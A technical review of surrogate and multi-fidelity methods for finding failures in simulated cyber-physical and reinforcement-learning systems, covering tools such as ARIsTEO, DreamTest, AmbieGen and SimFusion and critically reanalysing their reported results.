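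Jodat and colleagues then trained RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if–then rules, on the labelled tests. They compared its rules with those learned from three other sets of tests, in which every label came from a simulation. One set was random. The other two concentrated on the boundary between passes and failures, which was located with a regression tree for one set and logistic regression for the other. The regression-tree method finds the leaf on each side of the failure limit with the predicted value closest to it, then samples within 5% of the thresholds that define those two leaves. For a trigger-distance threshold of 35 metres, it would sample distances from 33.25 to 36.75 metres.

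All four methods had the same time budget. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, reports these averages over 16 requirements, which the researchers measured on new random tests:

| Tests used to learn the rules | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with the interval rule | 83% | 72% | 88% |
| Boundary from a regression tree | 78% | 64% | 85% |
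| Boundary from logistic regression | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 72% | 57% | 83% |

The interval rule gave significantly better rules than random testing on 14 of the 16 requirements, but more than a quarter of the scenarios its rules flagged as failures actually passed. Jodat and colleagues also compared their method with Alhazen, an existing tool that learns decision trees of failures, which they adapted to numeric inputs. They made this comparison on the four slowest cases, three requirements for an aircraft autopilot and one for a network traffic controller, and their method was significantly more accurate on three of the four.

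The rules were most useful for finding tests with invalid inputs. Jodat and colleagues call failures caused by such inputs spurious, a different use of the word from its use for failures that do not recur in the reference simulator. In one test scenario, the autopilot has to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. One rule predicted a failure whenever, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch control pointed the nose down by 28 degrees or more and the throttle was almost closed. The aircraft's handbook says that to climb, the pilot must raise the throttle and must not point the nose down, so no autopilot could have passed these tests.

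The researchers kept only rules that held for every matching test in their data. Of the 56 rules for the autopilot, 47 describe invalid tests, according to the handbook. The other nine could describe invalid tests or real faults. For the traffic controller, a network engineer with more than 25 years of experience confirmed all seven rules. One of them limits the combined traffic in three of the controller's eight classes to 75% of their total capacity. The engineer could not have worked out this limit from experience, but the researchers could check in the controller's source code that these three classes have priority over the others.

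None of the 47 confirmed autopilot rules and only two of the seven traffic rules could be learned from the initial simulations alone. This supports using the surrogate, but it also means the rules depend on predicted labels. If the surrogate wrongly labelled a whole region as failing, that region could become a rule with no exceptions. Simulating a few scenarios that match each rule would catch such an error before anyone excludes those scenarios from testing.

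### More of the same failure

Jodat and colleagues warn that a small change to a failing test often produces another failure with the same cause. Their method would have beaten its rivals by a large margin if judged by failure counts, but the improvement in rule accuracy was between 2% and 14%, which they consider the more realistic figure.

Near-duplicate failures are a bigger problem for a search that concentrates on known failing regions, because it makes small changes by design, but other generators produce them too. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a tool that finds many valid failures, a large share of which are minor variations on the same behaviour. The tool filters out near-duplicates using a threshold calibrated on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios, then groups the remaining failures by the sequence of events between the two cars.

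Filtering removes duplicates but cannot recover failures that the search never reached. After its first tree, NSGAII-DT simulates new scenarios only inside the leaves with mostly failures, so later trees add almost no information about the rest of the search space. In the invented braking tree, the leaf with a trigger distance of 35 metres or more contains 40 scenarios and one failure. That failure could be a chance result at the edge of the range, or the only sign that the software fails to recognise pedestrians in some situation, but the algorithm does not search that leaf further in either case. In Ben Abdessalem's settings, the tree also stops dividing any group that contains less than 10% of all scenarios, so a small cluster of failures can stay hidden in a leaf of mostly passes.

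This is less of a problem for NSGA-II-SVM because its genetic search can leave the predicted region, although its starting population consists mainly of known failures. A simpler safeguard is to use part of the simulation budget for random scenarios outside the failing leaves. If an undiscovered cluster fills 2% of the 35-metre leaf, 50 random runs there have a 64% chance of hitting it at least once, and 100 runs have an 87% chance. At 30 seconds per run in CARLA, the 100 runs would take 50 minutes.

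## Surrogates that imitate the whole run

Most of the surrogates described so far learn from a scenario's settings and one result, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian or a pass/fail verdict, and don't use the rest of the trace. Other surrogates learn how the system's state changes from one moment to the next. They then predict a whole trace for a new scenario, and the tester applies the usual fitness functions and oracle to it.

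One run then supplies thousands of training examples instead of one. A tester can also change a requirement without retraining the surrogate, because the requirement applies only to the finished trace. But each step builds on the previous prediction, so errors can accumulate over a run. In the survey by Nejati and colleagues, five of the 14 papers used surrogates that predict a series over time.

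### Fitting a small dynamic model

ARIsTEO, a tool built by Menghi and colleagues, uses a surrogate that imitates the whole run. A scenario for their satellite model consists of a temperature curve for each of four components, and each curve passes through 16 chosen values. The search looks for curves that make the satellite drift more than two degrees from its target orientation. The simulation records a value about every 0.03 seconds, so one run of the 24-hour test, which takes 84 minutes to compute, yields nearly 2.8 million time steps. A surrogate that predicted only the fitness value would get a single training example from the same run.

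ARIsTEO fits its surrogate by system identification, which means estimating a system's equations from its recorded inputs and outputs. One of the simplest forms is the ARX model (autoregressive with exogenous input). With orders 2, 2 and 2, it is

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−2) + b₂·u(t−3) + e(t).

Here y is the output, u is the input, t counts time steps, and e is the residual error. With these orders, the model uses two past outputs and two past inputs, and an input takes two steps to affect the output. Fitting the model means choosing a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise the mean squared error on the recorded runs.

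Suppose the fit gives a₁ = 1.6, a₂ = −0.8 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.1, and the input jumps from 0 to 10 at step 0. The predicted output stays at 0 for two steps, then rises through 1.0, 3.6, 7.0, 10.3, 12.8 and 14.3 to a peak of 14.7, and eventually settles at 10. If the output has to stay below 14, the surrogate predicts that it will exceed the limit by 0.7.

The search works as follows:

1. Run the real model on one input and fit the surrogate to the result.
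2. Search the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement.
3. Run that input on the real model. If it violates the requirement there too, report it and stop.
4. Otherwise the failure was spurious. Add the new run to the training data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

As with SAMOTA, the final simulation keeps spurious failures out of the results, but the search can still miss failing scenarios that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

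An ARX model is also linear, so doubling the input in the example doubles the peak. A gearbox that changes gear is not linear. Menghi and colleagues therefore compared seven kinds of equation, two of them nonlinear, with five settings each. They ran each of the 35 versions 100 times on five small models and judged them by how often and how quickly they led to a real violation, not by prediction accuracy. They chose a Box–Jenkins model, which describes the noise in more detail than ARX and succeeded in 46% of searches. A state-space model succeeded in 52% but needed more rounds, and each round on the satellite takes hours.

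### The original results

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, an established tool that searches the real model directly. The small models run so quickly that fitting a surrogate takes longer than the simulations it saves, so giving both tools equal time on them would have been misleading. They instead timed both tools on the satellite model, where each round after the first took about 2.7 hours with ARIsTEO and 2.3 with S-TaLiRo. They used these times to calculate equivalent budgets for the small models, such as five rounds of ARIsTEO against seven of S-TaLiRo. The table shows how often each tool found a violation, averaged over six such budgets with 100 searches each.

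| Model | ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care controller | 31% | 12% |
| Smart home, one input | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, two inputs | 7% | 8% |

ARIsTEO succeeded about twice as often (48% against 24%). The paper's figure of 24% more violations is the difference in percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from the automatic transmission.

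On the satellite, ARIsTEO looked for violations of three requirements of increasing severity, each with a wide and a more realistic range of temperatures. It found a violation in all six cases in its first round, after about four hours. S-TaLiRo found none for the two most severe requirements in the same time, but at 2.3 hours per round, four hours allows only one or two simulations, too few for a search to learn from its results. The comparison suggests that violations were not common enough for a random input to find one, but it does not show how long a direct search would have taken.

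### Three years of competition

ARIsTEO then took part in the ARCH competition, a yearly comparison of tools for testing models like these. Nejati and colleagues compiled its results from 2020 to 2022. ARIsTEO used the ARX model with orders 2, 2 and 2 throughout, and could run the real model up to 300 times per search. The table shows some results for the option that let each team choose the shape of the input signals. Each cell gives the share of successful searches and the average number of simulations they needed.

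| Requirement | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: engine speed below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 50/50 (4.4) | 50/50 (4.1) | 10/10 (5.4) |
| Transmission: car speed below 120 for 20 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0/10 |
| Levitating magnet: position settles after each change of target | 50/50 (62.8) | 50/50 (62.8) | 1/10 (299) |
| Line of cars: gap between the last two cars keeps returning to at least 8 | 50/50 (1.0) | 0/50 | 0/10 |
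| Steam condenser: pressure stays within limits | 50/50 (1.0) | 0/50 | 0/10 |

The results for the first two requirements hardly changed, but several others changed sharply because of mistakes in the set-up. The 2020 version had the gap between the cars backwards, as y₄ − y₅ instead of y₅ − y₄, so the first simulation always broke the requirement. The condenser test had used a longer simulation and fewer points to define the input. For two more requirements, ARIsTEO had searched the wrong inputs, and its success rate fell from 100% to zero after the correction.

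Nejati and colleagues attribute the change in the magnet results to a typing error that made the requirement apply until second 18 instead of second 37. The error can't be the whole explanation, because any run that breaks the shorter version also breaks the longer one. Correcting it should therefore have made violations easier to find.

Running each discovered test on the real model didn't expose these mistakes, because that run used the same faulty oracle or inputs. *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that repeated the submitted tests with an independent checker. One participating tool, FalCAuN, learns a simplified state machine that imitates the real model. With free input shapes, it reported violations of three transmission requirements in all 30 searches, but the checker confirmed only two. The organisers attribute this to the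 coarseness of its imitation.

The 2022 report also includes uniform random testing. With free input shapes, ARIsTEO and random testing both broke ten requirements in every search. ARIsTEO needed fewer simulations on average for seven of them and more for three, but most differences were small. Random testing also broke the magnet requirement in all ten searches, after 39 simulations on average, while ARIsTEO broke it in one. The organisers had removed the limit on simulations that year but ARIsTEO kept its own, which gave random testing an advantage.

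Part-X broke the speed requirement that ARIsTEO never broke. It divides the search space and fits local Kriging models to the signed distance, and it succeeded in all ten searches after 30 to 35 simulations on average. Predicting that one number worked better here than imitating the run with a linear equation. The competition used the same simple surrogate for every model, and ARIsTEO's team points out that a better-chosen one could improve its results.

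### Learning from an agent's training log

Agents trained by reinforcement learning provide another source of traces. Such an agent practises in thousands of simulated runs, and the training software can record each one. INDAGO, the tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses these logs to predict failures without any new simulations. They tested it on three agents:

- A parking agent steers a car into a target slot. A scenario has 24 numbers, which give the target, the car's starting position and direction, and which of the 20 slots are occupied.
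- A humanoid robot has to walk without falling. A scenario has 47 numbers, the starting positions and speeds of its joints.
- A small simulated car, DonkeyCar, follows a road using its camera. A scenario describes the road as 12 pairs of a command and a value, such as a left turn of a certain length.

INDAGO's search starts either from random scenarios or from ones that failed during training. It can mutate a random parameter, or use the classifier's gradient to pick the parameter that most influences the predicted probability of failure. The final agent may have learned to handle an old failure, but a small change to the scenario can make it fail again. For example, an agent that now parks in a tight slot might fail if the car starts out facing the other way.

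The classifiers were weak. Biagiola and Tonella preferred precision to recall and required a recall of only 10%. On held-out data, precision and recall were 24% and 17% for the parking classifier, 25% and 12% for the car, and 62% and 48% for the humanoid. In Ramai's later test, the parking classifier had a precision of 10% and a recall of 42%. The classifiers were difficult to train partly because an agent tries random actions while it learns, so a failure in the log may reflect bad luck rather than a hard scenario.

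*Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, replaced the classifier with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, and found 27.8% more parking failures over 50 experiments. Like INDAGO, this version learns only from the scenario and its outcome.

### Imagining the run

*DreamTest* uses the rest of the log to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next from the current state and an action. World models are common in reinforcement learning, where agents train inside them, but according to the paper, this is their first use as surrogates for testing such agents.

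The model's internal state combines a memory of the run so far with a random component, so the same scenario can unfold in different ways. At each step the model predicts what the agent will observe, the reward it will receive, its next action, whether the run ends, and whether it ends in failure. The model imitates both the agent and its surroundings, so scoring a scenario requires neither the simulator nor the agent.

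Standard world models of this type start from observations of a run in progress, but a new scenario has no observations yet. DreamTest therefore learns to compute the initial state from the scenario's settings. It also feeds those settings to the model at every step, so the shape of the road is still available when the imagined car reaches a bend.

During training, the model receives the real observation at each step of a recorded run. When it scores a new scenario, it continues from its own predictions alone. Training therefore also penalises the difference between the state it predicts without the next observation and the state it computes with that observation. For two of the three agents, the penalty also covers predictions several steps ahead.

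To score a scenario, DreamTest imagines several runs, or rollouts. In each one, d(t) is the predicted probability that the run ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and y(t) is the predicted probability of failure if it ends there. The probability that the run is still going after step t is

S(t) = S(t−1)·(1 − d(t)), with S(0) = 1.

The run therefore ends at exactly step t with probability S(t−1)·d(t), and the rollout's score is

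s = Σ S(t−1)·d(t)·y(t).

Any probability left over when the rollout stops goes to its last step. Suppose a rollout has three steps:

| Step | d(t) | Probability of ending here | y(t) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.045 left over = 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The score is 0.65. If another rollout of the same scenario scores 0.15, their average is 0.40. Each failure prediction is weighted by the probability that the run ends at that moment, because the model learns to predict failure only from the final moment of each recorded run. Its failure predictions mean little for moments when the run is unlikely to end.

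The paper tested how much each part of the method contributes, using the area under the precision-recall curve. For the car, the full method scored 0.393, compared with 0.283 for a single rollout and 0.150 when using only the failure prediction at the last step. A classifier that used the world model's representation of the scenario without imagining the run scored 0.177. For the humanoid, imagining the run made almost no difference (0.210 against 0.205), probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

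### Stale labels and replayed failures

A training log records how the agent performed at that point in training. The finished agent may easily handle a scenario that it failed midway through training, which makes the recorded label stale. Earlier evaluations of these surrogates had treated the recorded labels as correct. *DreamTest* reran the held-out scenarios with the finished agent to see how many labels changed.

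| Agent | Scenarios rerun | Failure became pass | Pass became failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Only 2% of the parking labels changed in the rerun, but failures were rare to begin with. The finished agent passed roughly 60% of the approximately 118 parking scenarios that had counted as failures. The share was about the same for the humanoid and nearly 40% for the car. Not every change means that the agent improved, because the humanoid and car simulators can give different results for the same scenario, and the paper reran each scenario only once.

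The correction applies only to the evaluation. The surrogates still learned from the recorded labels, so they may rate a scenario as dangerous because an earlier version of the agent failed it.

Searches that start from recorded failures have another problem, because they can return the same scenarios again. On the car, a genetic search guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 proposals, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. The paper therefore counts only novel failures: scenarios that fail in the simulator and differ from every recorded failure in at least one value after rounding to four decimal places. This rule removes copies, but a road with one bend a hundredth of a degree sharper still counts as new. (The paper also groups the failures by behaviour.)

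### How well the imagined runs predict failures

To compare predictions, *DreamTest* used the classifier from INDAGO, a variant of it that predicts how close a run came to failure, and the three model types used in SAMOTA: Kriging, polynomials and radial basis functions. It tested them on held-out scenarios from the log and on five sets of scenarios unlike those in the training data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, measured against what the finished agent did.

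| Scenarios | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, from the log | 0.120 | 0.061 | yes |
| Parking, target slots not in the training data | 0.067 | 0.058 | no |
| Parking, starting positions outside the trained range | 0.203 | 0.083 | yes |
| Humanoid, from the log | 0.198 | 0.177 | no |
| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 | yes |
| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 | no |
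| DonkeyCar, from the log | 0.422 | 0.304 | yes |
| DonkeyCar, 20% of roads with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 | yes |

DreamTest has the highest average in every row, but its scores are still low. It scores 0.120 on the parking scenarios from the log. A random ranking would score 0.014, the share of those scenarios that fail, so DreamTest is a large improvement but still far from reliable. Its scores are higher on some unfamiliar sets, probably because those sets contain more failures, which raises the score of any ranking. The higher scores therefore don't show that DreamTest predicts better there.

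The paper then compared how many novel failures each surrogate found when a search proposed 50 scenarios for simulation. It tried three searches:

- ranking, which scores 3,000 candidates and proposes the top 50
- a genetic algorithm
- a hill climb along the gradient of the surrogate's score, which works only with DreamTest and INDAGO's classifier.

Each surrogate was an ensemble of ten models. The table shows the best combination with DreamTest and the best with any other surrogate, with results averaged over ten repetitions.

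| Agent | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climb) | 11.2 (INDAGO's classifier, genetic) | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (INDAGO's classifier, hill climb) | 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (radial basis functions, ranking) | 0.005 |

The humanoid difference is not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one novel failure in 50 runs for the parking agent and the car, and at most four for the humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus, the extension by Bartlett and colleagues that also rewards diversity, found 5.7 novel failures on the parking task, the only task its published code supports.

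The choice of search mattered as much as the surrogate. On the car, DreamTest found 12.2 novel failures with ranking but 3.8 with the genetic algorithm, fewer than two simpler surrogates found with the same algorithm. On the parking task, it found 6.6 with ranking and 14.5 with the hill climb. A tester cannot know in advance which search will suit a new agent, so a first attempt would probably do worse than the best combinations in the table.

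Ensembles also made a large difference. With one model instead of ten, DreamTest's best results fell to 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7, and on the humanoid its lead over the best other single model shrank to one failure.

One world model takes about 20 minutes to train for the parking agent or the humanoid and about an hour for the car, compared with less than ten minutes for INDAGO's classifier. Training ten models for the car one after another therefore takes about ten hours. The best other surrogate would need about 90 simulations instead of 50 to match DreamTest's 12.2 failures, assuming it kept finding failures at the same rate. Even if that surrogate took no time to train, running 40 fewer simulations would make up for ten hours of training in a single search only if each simulation took at least 15 minutes. The car's simulations take well under a minute, so training the models is worthwhile only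 if the tester reuses them for many searches or runs tests on slow simulators or physical robots.

### Why every proposal still needs a real run

Even the best DreamTest combinations found novel failures in only 24% to 43% of their proposals. Under ranking, the agent passed almost all the other proposed scenarios. Without simulation to check the proposals, most of the failures reported to a tester would be spurious.

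The scores cannot separate the two groups. *DreamTest* shows the model more failures during training than occur in the log, so that it learns from enough of them, and this distorts the predicted probabilities. A score of 0.65 only ranks a scenario above one that scores 0.40, and doesn't mean a 65% chance of failure.

The imagined runs also drift from real ones. After 30 steps, the typical error in the predicted trajectory was 0.62 for parking, 0.48 for the humanoid and 0.55 for the car, in units of the data's standard deviation. Always predicting the average trajectory from the training data gave errors of 0.91, 0.53 and 0.60, so the model was only slightly better for the humanoid and the car. An imagined car run sometimes continues past the point where the real car crashed. The model can still rank scenarios correctly if these errors affect most of them similarly, but a single imagined crash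 is poor evidence that the real system would crash.

Simulating the proposed tests shows which predicted failures are spurious, but not which real failures the search missed. Random testing on the car found at most 0.7 novel failures in 50 runs, which suggests that a pool of 3,000 random roads contains up to about 40. The ranking search proposed 50 roads from such a pool and found about 12 failures. The rest, perhaps more than two dozen, would be among the 2,950 roads the search never ran.

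## Choosing between a fast and a detailed simulator

DreamTest's world model has to learn a car's motion from recorded runs. A simple simulator computes the motion from equations an engineer wrote, so it needs little or no training data, and the engineer knows what it leaves out. A tester who has both a fast and a detailed simulator must decide which scenarios to run in each.

### Scoring roads with a simplified car

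One option is to search with the fast model alone and run only the best results in the detailed simulator. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, do this with AmbieGen, the road generator that gives invalid roads a fitness of zero. The system under test is the driving agent built into BeamNG, which they describe as a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles. Their simplified car has neither a camera nor a network. It is a point with a heading θ and a speed v, and it follows three rules:

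- Its position changes by v·cos θ and v·sin θ per second.
- If it is further than a set limit from the centre of the lane, it turns back at a rate of arctan(k/v) and slows down at a rate α.
- Otherwise it drives straight on and speeds up at a rate β.

Humeniuk and colleagues recorded the real agent's paths in BeamNG and adjusted k, α, β and the starting speed to bring the simplified car's paths as close to them as possible. They measured closeness by the Hausdorff distance, roughly the gap between two paths where they are furthest apart. The best settings still left an average gap of 13.7 metres, more than the width of three ordinary lanes. Some of this gap may arise because the recordings stop when the agent leaves its lane.

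The search only needs this rough model to rank roads by how far the car drifts from the centre. The model cannot predict whether the agent will stay in its lane. Scoring one road takes about 14 milliseconds. In a two-hour experiment, each search scored 5,100 roads and sent its final front, about seven roads, to BeamNG. AmbieGen repeated these steps until the two hours ran out, and Humeniuk and colleagues ran the whole experiment 30 times.

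AmbieGen found an average of 14 failures in two hours. A similar search that computed fitness in BeamNG found fewer in at least 99.6% of pairwise comparisons between runs. Random search scored about as many random roads with the simplified car and sent only the best one to BeamNG. It found eight failures, which was also more than the search in BeamNG found. Frenetic, the strongest tool in a 2021 competition, found 14, the same as AmbieGen.

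About 10% of AmbieGen's valid roads revealed a failure in BeamNG (14 of 138), compared with 12% of the random search's (8 of 65), so the genetic search did not make each run more likely to reveal a failure. AmbieGen's advantage was that it produced seven roads from each batch of evaluations instead of one.

The simplified car steers by its own rule, so AmbieGen finds roads that are hard for almost any car to follow. If the network misreads the lane markings on a gentle bend, the simplified car still drives through, and the search does not favor that road. A second experiment, with a mobile robot that crosses a room full of obstacles, used an even looser substitute as the fitness, the length of the route that a standard planning algorithm finds when it knows every obstacle in advance. AmbieGen found nine failures in two hours and random search found two, but this search would miss a robot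 that gets stuck in a simple room with a short route.

### Correcting the fast result

A tester can also use the fast simulator to predict the detailed one. The usual statistical form, which *Parallel Multi-Fidelity Expected Improvement Method for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) uses under the name co-kriging, is

f_detailed(x) = ρ · f_fast(x) + δ(x).

The scale ρ is a single number, and the correction δ is a Kriging model fitted to scenarios run in both simulators.

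Suppose the fast simulator gives smallest distances of 1, 3 and 6 metres for three braking scenarios, and the detailed one gives 0.3, 2.1 and 4.8. If the fast results are scaled by ρ = 0.9, the correction is −0.6 metres in all three scenarios. If the fast simulator then gives 2 metres for a new scenario, the predicted detailed result is 0.9 × 2 − 0.6 = 1.2 metres. The correction is often much simpler than the fitness function, so a few detailed runs are enough to learn it.

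The uncertainty has two parts, because the variance of the prediction is

ρ² · σ²_fast(x) + σ²_δ(x).

If the model's standard deviation is 2 metres for the fast result and 0.5 metres for the correction, the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.87 metres. One fast run removes the uncertainty in the fast result and leaves 0.5 metres, which only a detailed run can remove.

The method fails where the correction changes abruptly. Suppose the fast simulator gives the car's software a pedestrian's position directly, but in the detailed simulator the software fails to recognise the pedestrian. The car stops in time in the fast simulator and hits the pedestrian in the detailed one, and the true correction to the distance between them is −3.6 metres. A model that predicts −0.6 ± 0.5 metres is wrong by six standard deviations.

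### Choosing the scenario and the simulator together

Bayesian optimisation is a search that fits a Kriging model to the runs so far, picks the most useful next run, and refits. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extend it to several simulators. Their fitness is a signed distance that is negative for a failure. For every scenario x and simulator i, their algorithm estimates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about where the worst scenario lies, and picks the pair with the highest

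(expected information from running x in simulator i) / (cost of simulator i).

If a detailed run would provide 0.9 units of information and a fast run 0.2, the detailed run provides more information per unit of compute when it uses four times as much compute as the fast run (0.225 against 0.2), but less when it uses 20 times as much (0.045 against 0.2).

The experiments tested controllers in five small environments, using fast simulators made by changing the settings of the detailed ones. The table shows the reduction in simulation cost per real failure found, compared with Bayesian optimisation on the detailed simulator alone. Each range covers two versions of the method, one with two simulators and one with three.

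| Test | Cost of a detailed run relative to a fast one | Share of runs in the detailed simulator (two simulators) | Reduction in cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.8 | 23% | 32–50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% | 65–69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 11% | 18–26% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 8% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 61–70% |

The savings come from runs that use less compute, not from better choices of scenario. For the same 200 steps, searching only in the detailed simulator found more real failures in every test except the lunar lander. In the highway test with two simulators, the 200 steps used about 17% as much compute as 200 detailed runs. Compute per failure fell by only 26%, so the search must have found less than a quarter as many failures as the detailed-only search.

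Shahrooei and colleagues use "fidelity" loosely. In the merging and roundabout tests, the simulators differ mainly in how cautiously the other cars drive, which changes the traffic more than it simplifies the calculation. It is hard to see why this would make a roundabout run take 27 times less computation. Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that a linear link between simulators may be too simple, and that the signed distance is not a continuous function of the scenario.

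In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues varied the frame rate, which is how often the simulator updates the world per simulated second. Most simulators already let users set it. In MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, a run at 10 frames per second takes a sixth as much computation as one at 60. The team scored 1,000 random scenarios at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second on a scale from 0 (full of violations) to 1 (none). For 92.5% of the scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05 from one frame rate to the next. These small changes can add up, so the scores at 10 and 60 frames per second may differ by more than 0.05. The other 7.5% shared no road shape or other visible feature that a tester could use to set them aside.

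Kriging failed on the scenarios, which consist of 461 numbers each, with an R² of −20.7. A random forest, which scored 0.83, replaced it. That score may be too high if the cross-validation split the 4,000 results at random without keeping each scenario's four results together, because the forest could then often predict a result from the same scenario's result at another frame rate.

The MFBO-Drive method picks the scenario that looks most dangerous or most uncertain at 60 frames, then runs that scenario at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is close enough to the one at 60 frames. In preliminary trials, the search relied too much on runs at low frame rates and settled on misleading scenarios, so its developers force a run at 60 frames with a probability of 10%.

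Over 50 repetitions with a budget of 100 full-rate runs, MFBO-Drive was 16.8% more cost-effective than Bayesian optimisation at 60 frames alone. This measure averages, over the whole budget, the gap between the worst scenario found so far and the worst in a pool of 100,000. The lead was statistically significant after a sixth of the budget but had disappeared by the end, so Osikowicz and colleagues recommend the method for tight budgets.

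### Predicting whether two simulators agree

All these methods need the fast simulator's numerical results to help predict the detailed simulator's. SimFusion relies on a weaker condition because it only predicts whether both simulators would reach the same verdict. Sorokin, Stocco and Biagiola (2025) had already used predicted disagreements to skip runs in a search with several simulators.

SimFusion works in two phases. Before the search:

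1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. Train a classifier that takes a scenario's parameters and returns C(s), the probability that the simulators agree on scenario s.
3. Choose a threshold, which was 0.8 in all three tests.

During the search, NSGA-II generates scenarios as usual. SimFusion runs a scenario in the fast simulator if C(s) is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. That simulator provides both the scenario's fitness values and its verdict. After the search, a failure found in the fast simulator counts only if it recurs in the detailed one.

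Both simulators must run the same scenario, or the labels will reflect mismatched set-ups. For the braking and cut-in tests, Sorokin and colleagues compared the paths the two simulators produced. For the highway test, they used the framework from *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues, 2025), which runs the same scenarios in a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional simulator.

The threshold came from the Youden index, which is the share of agreeing scenarios sent to the fast simulator plus the share of disagreeing ones sent to the detailed simulator, minus one. Suppose the simulators agree on 78 of 100 scenarios. A threshold of 0.8 might send 60 agreeing and five disagreeing scenarios to the fast simulator, for an index of 0.54. A threshold of 0.95 might send 30 agreeing scenarios and one disagreeing one, for an index of 0.34. The index is higher at the lower threshold, even though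 that threshold lets through five wrong verdicts instead of one. It weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a missed failure is worse than an unnecessary detailed run.

### How often the simulators agree

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and report matching verdicts for 78.5% of scenarios with Autoware Mini, the software in the braking and cut-in tests, and for 62.3% with FrenetiX, the motion planner in the highway test. Nearly all the matching verdicts were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios, about ten, failed in both simulators.

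They also say that the fast simulator missed real failures much more often than it reported spurious ones, but the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply the opposite. Those figures determine the share of every combination of verdicts:

| Verdicts | Figures labelled Autoware Mini | Figures labelled FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 61% | 77% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Only the fast simulator fails | 24% | 17% |
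| Only the detailed simulator fails | 13% | 5% |
| Total agreement | 62% | 78.5% |

The agreement rates match the published ones if the two systems are swapped, so the paper has probably mislabelled one set. Spurious failures outnumber missed ones in both columns, which contradicts the paper's description. Either the description or the figures must be wrong.

The quality of the classifiers is also hard to judge. The best ones had F₁ scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.87 for braking, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for the highway. But a rule that always predicts agreement would score 0.77 if 62% of scenarios agree and 0.88 if 78.5% do. The highway classifier scores lower than this rule at either rate. The braking and cut-in classifiers score higher only if the 62% rate is the one for Autoware Mini.

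### More failures from fewer detailed runs

Sorokin and colleagues ran SimFusion six times on each test, with the same time budget as the search that used only the detailed simulator. The table gives averages per search.

| | Braking | Cut-in | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios evaluated, detailed only | 360 | 320 | 70 |
| Scenarios evaluated, SimFusion | 410 | 305 | 118 |
| Detailed runs during the search, SimFusion | 241 | 219 | 54 |
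| Confirmed failures, detailed only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Confirmed failures, SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |
| Groups of failures found, detailed only | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Groups of failures found, SimFusion | 94% | 100% | 88% |

Across the three tests, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as detailed-only testing, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It found 1.6 times as many as the surrogate baseline, which uses the interval rule to decide which runs to skip. The differences in failure counts were statistically significant.

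The group percentages somewhat favour SimFusion. It supplied about half of the pooled failures in the braking test, so its failures had the most influence on where groups could form.

On the braking test, SimFusion needed 44 seconds of search per confirmed failure. Collecting the paired runs took another 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, that time raises the figure to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate including its training. With only one search, SimFusion would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds of detailed-only testing, so it saves time only from the second search onward.

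### Where the extra failures come from

Faster simulation explains little of SimFusion's gain in the braking test. SimFusion sent about 41% of scenarios to a simulator less than twice as fast as the detailed one, which saved about 39 minutes per search and allowed 50 more scenarios. Failures more than tripled mostly because the share of scenarios that failed rose from about 20% to 60%. In the cut-in test, SimFusion found more failures than detailed-only testing even though it evaluated fewer scenarios.

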